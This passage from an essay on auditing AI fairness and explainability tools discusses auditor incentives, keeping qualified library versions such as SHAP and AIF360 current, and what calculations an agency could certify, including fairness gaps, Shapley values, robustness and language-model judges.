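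Making auditors responsible has a weakness, because the company under audit often pays the auditor, who gains little from finding a fault in a library that returns welcome results. Someone else should therefore review the file, and the auditor should publish it with the report. Maintainers would only have to state in the release notes when a fix changes results and which versions it affects, which no one else can do easily.

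### Keeping a qualified version current

Qualification takes time, so a qualified version may be out of date by the time anyone uses it. Etikala and Duran ran into this problem because they had planned to download existing check results for their installed packages. The main R repository mostly keeps results for current versions, and newer versions of some packages had been released.

Ferrocene shows that a funded team can keep the delay short. Ferrous Systems releases a version every three months, while the standard Rust compiler has a new one about every six weeks. One Ferrocene release included the improvements from both Rust 1.89 and 1.90. A fairness library needs less effort than a compiler, because once someone has written the reference tests, a computer can rerun them on each new version in minutes. AIF360's code has rarely changed lately, so keeping up with new releases would hardly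 be a problem.

Keeping an old version is risky when it contains faults that maintainers have since repaired. An auditor who kept SHAP 0.51.0 because it had passed qualification would also keep its errors with missing values on graphics processors. The auditor should then prohibit that use in the file until they have qualified the newer version. Keeping the old version with this restriction is still safer than updating without tests, because the newer version could contain an undiscovered fault.

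### Certifying a calculation when fairness is disputed

A gap in true positive rate between groups has one correct value for a given table of results, so an agency could certify that value, much as NIST certifies the coefficients of a regression. NIST does not certify that regression was the right method for a given research question. Similarly, no agency can certify a true fairness value for a model, because people will go on disagreeing about what makes a hiring process fair.

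Shapley values also have a correct answer once the tester has fixed the model, the background data and the rule for unknown features. For robustness, an agency could certify the smallest input change that makes a simple classifier err. For larger classifiers, it could publish the best attack found so far, much as NIST publishes the best solutions found for its nonlinear regression problems. Language model judges are harder to certify because people disagree about which answers are harmful. A file for a judge could report its error rates against a named set of human labels, but those rates may not hold when the judge scores another chatbot.

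The objection is stronger against a certificate that covers only the arithmetic. AIF360's average odds difference would pass because the code matches its formula, but it would fail if the file gave its intended use as "testing for equalized odds", because gaps in true and false positive rates can cancel out when they have opposite signs. An auditor should therefore write down the intended use before choosing the reference cases, and include at least one case where the formula could give the wrong answer for that use.
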